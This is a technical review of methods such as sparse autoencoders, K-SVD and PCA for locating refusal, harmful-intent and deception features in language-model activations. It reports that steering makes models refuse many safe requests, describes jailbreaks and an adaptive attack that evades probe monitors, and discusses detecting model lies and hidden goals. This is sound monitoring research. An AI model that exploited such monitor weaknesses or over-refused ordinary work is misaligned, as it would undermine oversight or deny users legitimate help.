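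### Two readings of the DB-KSVD results

Valentin and colleagues used DB-KSVD to learn dictionaries of 4,096 and 16,384 vectors with 20, 40 or 80 active components, and tested them on six SAEBench metrics: loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption, sparse probing, SCR and RAVEL. With 4,096 vectors, DB-KSVD beat ReLU SAEs on everything except automated interpretability and one sparse-probing setting. It was also generally competitive with newer SAE designs, except on automated interpretability. Results with 16,384 vectors were similar, but DB-KSVD did much better on absorption than almost all the SAEs.

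Valentin and colleagues conclude that classical optimisers can work at this scale, which their running times support directly. They also conclude that SAEs already find good solutions, since a completely different optimiser reached similar scores. They suggest that both methods may be close to the theoretical limit.

The second conclusion is less secure, because very different dictionaries can get similar benchmark scores, as Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs did. Both methods also minimise reconstruction error, so they may miss the same rare features. The similar scores are better evidence that the encoder's one-pass scoring is not the main limit on SAEs. If it were, a method that searches should have done clearly better, although matching pursuit is only an approximate search.

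Valentin and colleagues compared the dictionaries more directly on image models by using matching pursuit for both methods. On DINOv2-B with 32 active components, DB-KSVD explained slightly more variance (0.817 against 0.794), but the SAE was better at detecting an image class with a single component (0.932 against 0.893). The SAE's lead narrowed when the classifier could use more components. If the same is true of language models, SAEs would be preferable for finding a single component for refusal. The SAE's advantage may be partly due to the signs of the scores. About half of DB-KSVD's scores were negative, compared with 5% of the SAE's, so one DB-KSVD component may represent different things when its score is positive and when it is negative.

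For safety work, the small sample is a bigger concern. A feature present on one token in 100,000 appears about 26 times in 2.6 million activations and, on average, less than once in a batch of 65,536. K-SVD can hardly learn a direction from so few examples. The same feature would appear 40,000 times in four billion tokens, the smallest training set in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suite of SAEs. Valentin and colleagues saw little improvement after about 1.3 million activations, but they measured this by reconstruction error, which is a poor measure of how well rare features are learned.

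### How many active components are recoverable

Even a perfect search can fail if several sparse combinations give the same activation. Whether this can happen depends partly on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its vectors. If an activation is an exact sum of k dictionary vectors and

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other equally sparse combination produces it, and orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right one. Coherence can't be arbitrarily low in an overcomplete dictionary. For m vectors in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

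μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

With d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.019, so the condition can guarantee unique recovery for at most 26 active components. With 4,096 vectors, the limit is 36. Of the three sparsity levels that Valentin and colleagues tried, only 20 falls within these limits.

Actual dictionaries are worse than this best case. Among 16,384 random vectors, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.13, which lowers the limit to four active components. Some pairs of vectors in DB-KSVD's smaller dictionaries were almost perfectly aligned, and at a cosine of 0.9 the guarantee covers only one active component.

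However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The closest pair of vectors determines μ, even if most tokens use neither. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more optimistic estimate for well-spread vectors. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to k ln(m/k), which is about 430 for 80 active components out of 16,384. The constant of proportionality is uncertain, but 430 is well below 2,304. These results also assume a known dictionary and no noise, neither of which holds for real activations.

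The bound is therefore a reason to check the nearest neighbours of any component that seems to detect harmful intent, not a reason to reject an SAE with 80 active latents. If two vectors are nearly parallel, small differences between tokens can decide which one becomes active, and a monitor that uses only one of them will miss cases.

### What each SAE design repairs

The L1 penalty in the original ReLU design (the λ‖z‖₁ term in the loss) shrinks active scores. Later designs are mostly attempts to fix this shrinkage or the problems that earlier fixes introduced.

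| Design | Which latents are active | What it repairs | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Those with a positive score | – | Shrinks active scores |
| Gated | Those that a separate gate switches on | Shrinkage | Sparsity penalty needs tuning |
| TopK | The k highest-scoring on each token | Shrinkage, and the need to tune a penalty | Same number on simple and complex tokens |
| BatchTopK | The highest-scoring across a batch | TopK's fixed number per token | Needs a separate threshold after training |
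| JumpReLU | Those above their own learned threshold | Shrinkage and the fixed number | Harder to train and tune |
| Matryoshka | Depends on the design it is combined with | Absorption of general latents by specific ones | Slightly worse loss recovered |

JumpReLU can remove noise without shrinking genuine scores. Suppose interference gives a latent scores of up to 0.5 when its feature is off. A ReLU latent can remove this noise with an offset of −0.5, but a genuine score of 0.6 then becomes 0.1. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the noise to zero and leaves the 0.6 unchanged. The threshold is harder to learn than the offset because a tiny change in it usually doesn't affect the loss, so training has to use an approximate gradient.

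Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) chose JumpReLU for *Gemma Scope* because it gave slightly better reconstruction at a given sparsity and let the number of active latents vary. Barez and colleagues warn that such gains don't reliably improve downstream results. For someone looking for a refusal latent, the design probably matters less than whether an SAE exists for the right model and layer.

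### Failure modes that affect the choice

According to Barez and colleagues, 10 to 50% of the latents in a poorly tuned SAE may be dead, meaning that they almost never fire. This is mainly a problem for people who train their own SAEs. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports negligible numbers of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs, which were trained with an extra loss term that brings dead latents back into use. K-SVD can also waste capacity, by learning near-duplicate atoms.

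As a dictionary grows, one latent may split into several narrower ones. This helps if a latent for "bank" becomes one for investment banks and one for river banks. It is less helpful if a latent for harmful requests becomes dozens for particular crimes, because no single latent then detects harmful requests in general.

**Absorption** occurs when a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. Suppose a request about explosives contains two perpendicular features of strength 1, "harmful" and "explosives". Two separate latents need scores of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a score of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent, and the "harmful" latent fires on other harmful requests but not on those about explosives. Comparing the "harmful" latent with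 a linear probe on the same examples reveals these gaps. K-SVD's objective also favours merging two components, because this leaves room for another, so the objective doesn't explain K-SVD's good absorption scores.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

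In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a smaller setting. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of a vector's squared length unmatched.

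The unstable latents fired less often and usually responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. But removing a rare safety feature would also have little effect, so this doesn't show that unstable latents are safe to ignore. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same subspace, which suggests that the SAEs represented the same information along different axes. If a deception latent has no match in a second SAE, a small group of latents there may still detect deception together, which is worth testing.

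K-SVD also starts from random vectors, so it needs the same check. Refitting it takes minutes, whereas most people can't retrain a large SAE. They can at least compare public ones, because Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope include SAEs with different sparsity levels for the same layer.

### ITDA, a dictionary of stored activations

Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) avoids most of the training by using actual activations as dictionary vectors. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, build the dictionary as follows:

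1. Start with a few common activations, scaled to length one.
2. Reconstruct each new activation from the current dictionary by matching pursuit.
3. If the squared error exceeds a chosen threshold, add the new activation to the dictionary.
4. Remove duplicates.

A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error. The method uses about 1% of the tokens and time an SAE needs. On GPT-2 Small it took eight minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues also fitted it to Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, using a million activations and a consumer GPU.

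On two Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B it was substantially worse than SAEs, and Liu and Han later found that it did worse than ICA in sparse probing. Leask and colleagues don't recommend ITDA as a general replacement for SAEs where public ones exist.

Each component is labeled with the token and prompt that produced it, but the label can be misleading. One component in the 70-billion-parameter model came from the word "a", yet it responded most strongly to offers of help with homework. An activation usually contains several features, so a component copied from it will too.

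ITDA could still be useful for safety because it can add a component to its dictionary after reconstructing a single activation badly, while K-SVD and SAEs need many examples to learn one. An unfamiliar attack might therefore show up as a new component. A garbled web page would also produce one, so someone would have to check the additions.

### Costs and public releases

SAEs usually train on about a thousand times as many activations as the classical methods use.

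| Dictionary | Activations used | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAEs | 4 to 16 billion per SAE | About 20 PiB of stored activations and over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, for the whole suite |
| DB-KSVD on Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 million | About 8 minutes on 128 processor threads (4,096 vectors, 20 active) |
| ITDA on GPT-2 Small | About 1 million | About 8 minutes |

A pebibyte (PiB) is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored this much data because they trained more than 400 SAEs, many on the same activations, and running the language model again each time would have cost more. A single SAE needs much less storage than the suite, but the activations from even one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB for eight billion tokens. The 2.6 million activations for DB-KSVD take up about 24 GB, and ICA needs a similar amount of data.

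Newer releases are larger still. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. It also used Matryoshka training to fix flaws in the first release.

Someone who downloads an SAE avoids these costs, so the first thing to check is whether one exists for the model being studied. Many releases cover base models, but refusal is mostly a behaviour of chat models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main releases and adds a set for the chat versions of Qwen3.

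| Release | Models | SAE design | Chat models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | None |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | JumpReLU | Three layers of the 9B model |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU, with Matryoshka training | Yes |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | TopK | The 27B model |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 | JumpReLU | All |

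Qwen-Scope provides 544 SAEs, with two versions for each layer of its seven models. They cover only the residual stream, while the other four releases also include attention and MLP outputs.

Users also need to know which activations the developers left out. Gemma Scope excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen-Scope filtered out activations with extremely large norms, which came mostly from the first token, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen-Scope doesn't specify the threshold. Comparing such an SAE with PCA or K-SVD is fair only if both methods are scored on the same tokens.

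If a suitable public SAE exists, it is the better starting point for a broad search, since it was trained on far more text and its scores are never negative. Fitting K-SVD or ICA to the same layer then takes little compute and can show whether the SAE's larger dictionary helps with the concept in question. Without a public SAE, it makes sense to try the classical methods first and train an SAE only if they miss something that a probe can detect.

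Classical methods also make it practical to choose training data to suit a particular safety question. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that probably contains few harmful requests and even fewer refusals. With K-SVD, a researcher could fit one dictionary to ordinary conversations and another to a mixture in which a tenth of the requests are harmful, then see which components appear only in the second.

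## Finding refusal and harmful intent

Most of the evidence so far concerns general concepts such as news topics. Refusal and harmful intent are harder to study, because researchers often use the same words for three different things:

- **The request is harmful.** This is a property of the text, defined by human labels.
- **The model judges the request harmful.** This is a property of the model's internal state, which researchers can only infer.
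- **The model declines.** This is a property of the output, which anyone can check by reading the answer.

A model might answer a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. It might also refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that difference-in-means finds a direction with a strong causal influence on refusal. Such a direction is usually computed from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, so the two groups differ in both harm and refusal. If harm shifts the average activation by u and refusal shifts it by v, the difference in means is u + v. Harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses can be used to estimate u and v separately. Among answered requests, the mean for harmful ones minus the mean for harmless ones estimates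 u. Among harmless requests, the mean for refused ones minus the mean for answered ones estimates v. These estimates are rough, because harmful requests that get answered are often unusual in other ways too.

### PCA on matched requests

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, built a dataset that suits PCA well. They generated 100 pairs of questions with the same verb and similar lengths, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. They ran the questions through eight chat models with about seven billion parameters each, with and without safety prompts, which instruct the model to behave safely. They then fitted PCA to the final-layer activations at the last input token.

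The first two components largely separated harmful from harmless questions, even without a safety prompt. Yet some of these models often complied with harmful questions, so the information about harm didn't reliably lead to refusal. OpenChat 3.5, for example, complied with 67% of the harmful questions when sampled 20 times on each.

Safety prompts hardly improved the separation between harmful and harmless questions. They moved both in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses more. Llama 2's official safety prompt raised its refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. In these models, harm and refusal therefore vary along different directions in the plane of the first two components.

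Zheng and colleagues used labels to draw both boundaries, and each boundary could cut across the plane at any angle, so the result doesn't mean that one component stands for harm and the other for refusal. The matched pairs also made harm one of the largest sources of variation, which the variance formula for PCA suggests is necessary.

### What safety training changes

PCA did much worse in a study with more varied prompts. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In that setting, components taken directly from a model's activations failed to predict whether it would refuse. The result probably differs from Zheng and colleagues' because jailbreaks vary widely in style and length, so harm and refusal explain a smaller share of the variance.

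Pan and colleagues got better results by decomposing the change that the training caused:

1. Record the activations for the same prompts before and after safety training.
2. Fit a linear map, h_after ≈ W h_before + b.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of W − I, where I is the identity matrix.

If training changed nothing, W would equal I and there would be nothing to decompose. Otherwise, the leading right singular vectors are the directions in the original activations to which the change is most sensitive. Variation in topic or style that training did not affect mostly drops out.

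In later layers, the leading direction predicted refusal about as well as a supervised refusal direction. Smaller components responded to recognisable prompt styles. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. A single supervised direction would have combined these signals.

Some components predicted refusal well even though their cosine similarity to the supervised direction was near zero. This can happen because detection depends on the gap between two groups along the component relative to their spread, while the cosine depends on that gap relative to the full difference between the groups. Suppose refusal shifts activations by 1 along a component whose standard deviation is 0.2, and by 10 perpendicular to it. The component separates the groups almost perfectly, but its cosine with the difference-in-means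 direction is only 0.1, so a search by cosine alone would miss it.

The method needs copies of the model from before and after safety training, which outside researchers often lack. It also misses anything the model already represented that training left unchanged. Pan and colleagues note that this may include recognition of toxic content, so the method is better suited to finding refusal than harmful intent.

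### Separating harm latents from refusal latents

SAEs can divide the supervised direction into smaller parts. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten latents closest to a difference-in-means refusal direction, then ranked them by their estimated effect on the start of a refusal. The search used labels from the beginning, so it was not unsupervised discovery.

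They repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Latents that appeared in every category became the refusal set, which had 7 latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama. Latents specific to some categories became the harm set. This rule could put a latent for harm in general into the refusal set, because that latent would also appear in every category.

Interventions gave some support for the division between harm and refusal latents. Changing the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by about half in both models, while changing random latents reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that the harm latents act earlier and feed into refusal.

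Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests that the model had answered with plainly worded versions that it refused. In Llama, the refusal latents were 40% less active on the disguised versions, but the harm latents were only 10% less active. So the model still seems to have represented the harmful content when it failed to refuse. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, where the reductions were 73% and 49%.

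They then trained two kinds of probe on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. One kind took the full activation as input, and the other took only the refusal latents. The table shows each probe's accuracy on new requests, all of them harmful.

| Model | Probe reads | Plain requests | Disguised requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Full activation | 0.85 | 0.52 |
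| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full activation | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The refusal latents seem to generalise much better, but this depends on how the last column is scored. Yeo and colleagues count "harmless" as the correct answer for a disguised harmful request that the model answered, so the column measures whether a probe follows the model's behaviour. Llama's full-activation probe has an accuracy of 0.03 because it called 97% of these requests harmful. That is an excellent result for detecting harmful requests, and the refusal latents would catch only 34% of them.

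The experiment shows that the refusal latents predict whether the model will refuse better than the other probe does. It is weaker evidence for SAEs as a method, because the refusal latents were selected for their effect on refusal, while the other probe was trained on data in which harm and refusal always coincided. A difference-in-means refusal direction, also chosen for its effect on refusal, would have been a fairer baseline.

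### Strengthening refusal with a single latent

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used very little data to find a latent that increases refusal. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. When the model refused one dangerous request, fewer than 100 latents were active on at least two tokens of its response. They amplified these latents on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark, and kept the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

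The table compares clamping this latent at two strengths with using a system prompt to tell the model to consider safety. All values are percentages.

| Measure | No change | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard requests refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe WildGuard requests refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
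| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping greatly increased refusal of unsafe requests, but it also made the model refuse many safe ones and damaged its general performance. O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark question that the model refused, so refusals did not cause the lower benchmark scores. The latent, or clamping it on every token, must interfere with other computations. The system prompt raised refusal on WildGuard less than clamping did, but it worked better against multi-turn attacks and barely affected the benchmarks.

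O'Brien and colleagues didn't test a difference-in-means direction, so their results don't show that SAE directions have worse side effects than others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested both SAE and difference-in-means directions and found excessive refusal with both. It computed difference-in-means directions for 11 types of refusal, including crime, hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

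Even so, steering Gemma 2 9B with any of them made it refuse 92 to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100% of those it should answer. All the directions would look alike at rates this high, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ between directions, ranging from moral objections to expressions of confusion. Directions built from ten SAE latents also made the model refuse too much, rejecting 65 to 100% of the requests it should answer.

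Adding a fixed vector to every request makes refusal more likely whether or not the request is harmful. Steering only harmful requests toward refusal would require a detector for harmful intent, so good detection matters even to someone mainly interested in steering.

### Google DeepMind's negative result on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in requests. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less likely than a probe on the full activation to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They labelled a request harmful even if a jailbreak succeeded and the model answered it, so the probes were tested on the request's intent rather than the model's refusal.

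| | Training and validation | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Requests that only sound harmful, and ordinary chat |
| Jailbreaks added | Four | Two others |
| Rewrites that make a harmful text harmless | Count its words, or ignore it in a list | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

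The rewrites prevent a probe from succeeding through vocabulary alone. For example, a request to count the words in a dangerous question contains the same words as the question, but answering the request does no harm.

The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe on the full activation had an AUC of 1.0 in training and validation, and 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents did clearly worse and could not fully fit even the training data. Probes on roughly 5 to 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the opposite.

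One possible reason was that the public SAEs had not seen the model's own chat responses, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which removes the limit on the number of latents. Compared with probes on the original activations, AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs reduced the second drop to 0.039. So part of the problem is that the SAEs fail to preserve some information, and allowing more latents would not fix this.

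The team concluded that current SAEs do not isolate the concepts needed for this task, although a linear probe can find a useful direction. Because of this and other negative results, including the one from Kantamneni and colleagues, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

The SAEs did help the team find an unintended difference between the two training sets. One of the latents that best separated the sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe generalise better. They acknowledge that this slightly favoured the probe.

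Another limitation is that the baseline linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE could at best have tied it. The test was still informative because the SAE probes fell clearly short, but a harder test might show differences between methods that this one could not.

### Replies to the negative result

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test the quality of the SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier limited to a few of them might not generalise better. He thinks it would be fairer to have a person inspect the latents and exclude those that reflect accidental patterns. The team replied that a gap this large still counts against SAEs, whether it arises because the SAE is poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

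Another commenter pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE could capture the model's concept accurately and still lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Yeo and colleagues' probe experiment is close to that test, and the latents did better in it. Their experiment measured agreement with the model's behaviour, while the other study measured agreement with human labels, so the two don't contradict each other.

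In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that SAEs, though they may be less effective for acting on known concepts, are especially useful for discovering unknown ones. On this view, SAEs were unlikely to have an advantage in detecting harmful intent, which is a known concept with plenty of labelled data. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) makes a more favourable claim, but about defending models against jailbreaks rather than classifying requests.

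Later work also supports the team's view that linear probes could be practical monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that probes for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were about as robust to a fixed set of jailbreaks as fine-tuned language-model classifiers. It estimated that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate four-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion.

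However, near-perfect scores do not carry over to every dataset. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four model families. A probe trained on a base model stayed about as accurate on later versions of that model, even though training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one dataset also failed on another, which AUC does not measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

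Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe with an AUC of 0.933 blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapted to the defences. No comparable test shows whether SAE latents or classical components would do better. The DeepMind result is a good reason to prefer a linear probe to SAE latents for known kinds of harmful request, but neither is enough on its own.

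### Explaining a refusal direction with latents

SAEs might explain what a supervised direction contains, even if that direction works better. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an attempt to rebuild a refusal direction for Phi-3 Mini from a few latents. It used gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit that adjusts all the chosen scores together. A combination of two latents matched or exceeded the original direction's effect on refusal. Both seemed relevant, and one responded mainly to apologies.

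The post gives reasons for caution. The original direction came from an indirect comparison of model weights and may not have been a good direction. Using more or fewer than two latents gave worse results, and the safety scores came from one automated judge on 100 samples. Adding latents should bring a reconstruction closer to the original direction, so two latents might have done better because they left out noise, or by luck.

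Passing a steering vector directly through an SAE's encoder can be much more misleading. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) identify two reasons in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They studied a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

The first problem is that a steering vector, as a difference between activations, lacks the large common part m that real activations share. Training sets each latent's encoder offset b to cancel m. A latent with encoder weights w scores w·x + b before ReLU, with b close to −w·m, and the encoder still adds b when m is missing. One latent had an offset of about 86, so it scored 95.0 on the steering vector and 89.1 on a vector of zeros. The strongest latents for the two inputs were nearly the same, so the apparent explanation of the steering vector mostly described the SAE's offsets.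 Making the steering vector longer does not help because it does not restore m.

The other problem is that SAE scores cannot be negative, although a steering vector may reduce some features as well as increase others. Of the latents active on the corrigibility examples, 51.2% were more active on the negative examples, and the SAE gives such latents a score of zero on the steering vector. It can also give an irrelevant latent a positive score. For example, one latent was active mostly on negative examples and had a cosine of −0.82 with another that was rarely active. The steering vector pointed away from the first latent and therefore towards the second, so the SAE gave the second a positive score.

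Mayne and colleagues propose running the SAE on the positive and negative examples separately and subtracting the average scores. The encoder then receives only real activations, and the differences can be negative. For Phi-3 Mini's refusal direction, the post reports that this method and gradient pursuit picked out the same two latents. Those latents are therefore less likely to be artifacts of the problems Mayne and colleagues describe, though this evidence covers only Phi-3 Mini.

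Joad and colleagues provide broader evidence from 11 types of refusal. For each type, they selected the latents that fired more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They then added up the latents' decoder vectors, weighting each by its latent's score on real prompts. The result had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the supervised direction. Chance can't easily explain this match, because the ten closest of 131,072 random vectors in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions would together reach only about 0.21.

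Many latents appeared across types of refusal, while others were specific to one type. However, the selection compares groups that differ in both harm and refusal, and several shared latents have descriptions such as "harmful requests" and "prohibited content". Some of the latents in what Joad and colleagues call a refusal core may therefore detect harm. Their selection also leaves out latents that are more active on harmless requests, so it does not fully solve the problem of negative scores.

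### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fitted NMF, ICA, PCA, k-means and SAEs to the same activations and scored how well each recovers refusal. Liu and Han's comparison of ICA with SAEs covers general concepts, and the studies in this section use different models, prompts and definitions of success. It is therefore unknown whether classical methods find refusal better or worse than SAEs.

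In the closest comparison, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues used responses labelled very unsafe or safe, so their target was harmful answers rather than harmful requests. They matched each activation from an unsafe response with a similar one from a safe response and trained an SAE on the differences. Training on differences avoids the mismatch that Mayne and colleagues found. The SAE had only 16 latents, with about four active at a time.

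The latents split the unsafe direction into parts related to cyberattacks, explosives, disinformation and manipulation, among others. In both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, some latents represented statements that a request is illegal or prohibited. The direction meant to represent unsafe answers therefore also contained part of the model's tendency to object to them.

When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the SAE with singular value decomposition, neither method was consistently better, but only the SAE's directions became more specific as the number of components grew. This is evidence that a classical method can be competitive with an SAE when the data already isolate a safety contrast and a few broad directions are enough. Semi-NMF would be a natural addition to the comparison because it is very similar to an SAE with so few latents and non-negative scores.

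A full comparison would need both harmful and harmless requests, with some of each refused and some answered. Each component could then get two scores, one for separating harmful from harmless requests among those the model answered, and one for separating refused from answered requests among the harmful ones. A component that does well only when the harmful requests are also the refused ones could be detecting either harm or refusal.

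## Finding deception

A component labelled "deception" might respond to false statements, to text about deception, or to the model misleading someone on purpose. These are easy to confuse, but they can occur separately. A model can make a false statement because it is mistaken, summarise a novel about a con artist without deceiving anyone, or deliberately mislead someone with a true statement.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) narrows the target to knowing falsehoods, in which a model asserts something it believes to be false. The paper counts a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, the model reliably states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model must have learned it in training. This definition excludes true but misleading statements, but researchers can test it.

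The definition also shows when reading the transcript is enough to detect deception. If a model misreports a search result from earlier in the conversation, a careful reader can catch the lie. But the transcript isn't enough when a model denies having a hidden goal, because the same words may be true for one model and false for another.

### Matched prompts

To find out what a component tracks, a researcher can compare its scores on texts that differ in only one respect.

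| What the two texts share | What differs | What a difference in score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and sentence form | One statement is true and the other false | The component tracks falsehood |
| An honest narrator | Only one story is about a fraudster | It tracks text about deception |
| The opening words of a true fact | An earlier instruction to be honest or deceptive | It tracks the instruction, or an intention to deceive |
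| An instruction to be dishonest | One statement is true and the other false | It tracks falsehood or the user's expectations, depending on which scores higher |
| The same denial, word for word | Whether the model knows the denial is false | It tracks lying, or knowledge of the answer |

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives an example of the third comparison. The system prompt tells the model that it is an honest or a deceptive assistant, the user asks for a fact, and the answer begins "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe reads only these words, which are identical in both versions and contain nothing false. A probe that separates the two versions has therefore detected an instruction or a plan, not a lie.

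For the fourth comparison, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, the false statements would be the knowing falsehoods, so the two groups would give the same data opposite labels.

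Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUC of only about 0.55 on this dataset. With these labels, a probe that detected only falsehood would score far below 0.5, and one that detected broken expectations would score far above it, so the probes seem to track neither consistently. They did equally badly on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. But a probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. The activations therefore contain the necessary information, but a probe trained on one kind of falsehood learns the wrong direction.

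### Principal components of true and false statements

The best result for a classical method comes from the first comparison. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of statements that varied little except in whether they were true. Such data suit PCA well, as do the matched harmful and harmless questions. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the first two principal components visibly separated the true statements from the false ones. The first component for statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets.

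The axis that separated true from false statements about cities did not carry over to their negations, whose own axis was roughly perpendicular to it. In the early layers of the 13B model, the two axes pointed in opposite directions. A component that registered only whether a city and a country belong together would produce opposite axes, because adding "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing the pairing.

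PCA can also use pairs of answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, described this procedure:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Normalise the activations for the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, which removes the average difference between the two words.
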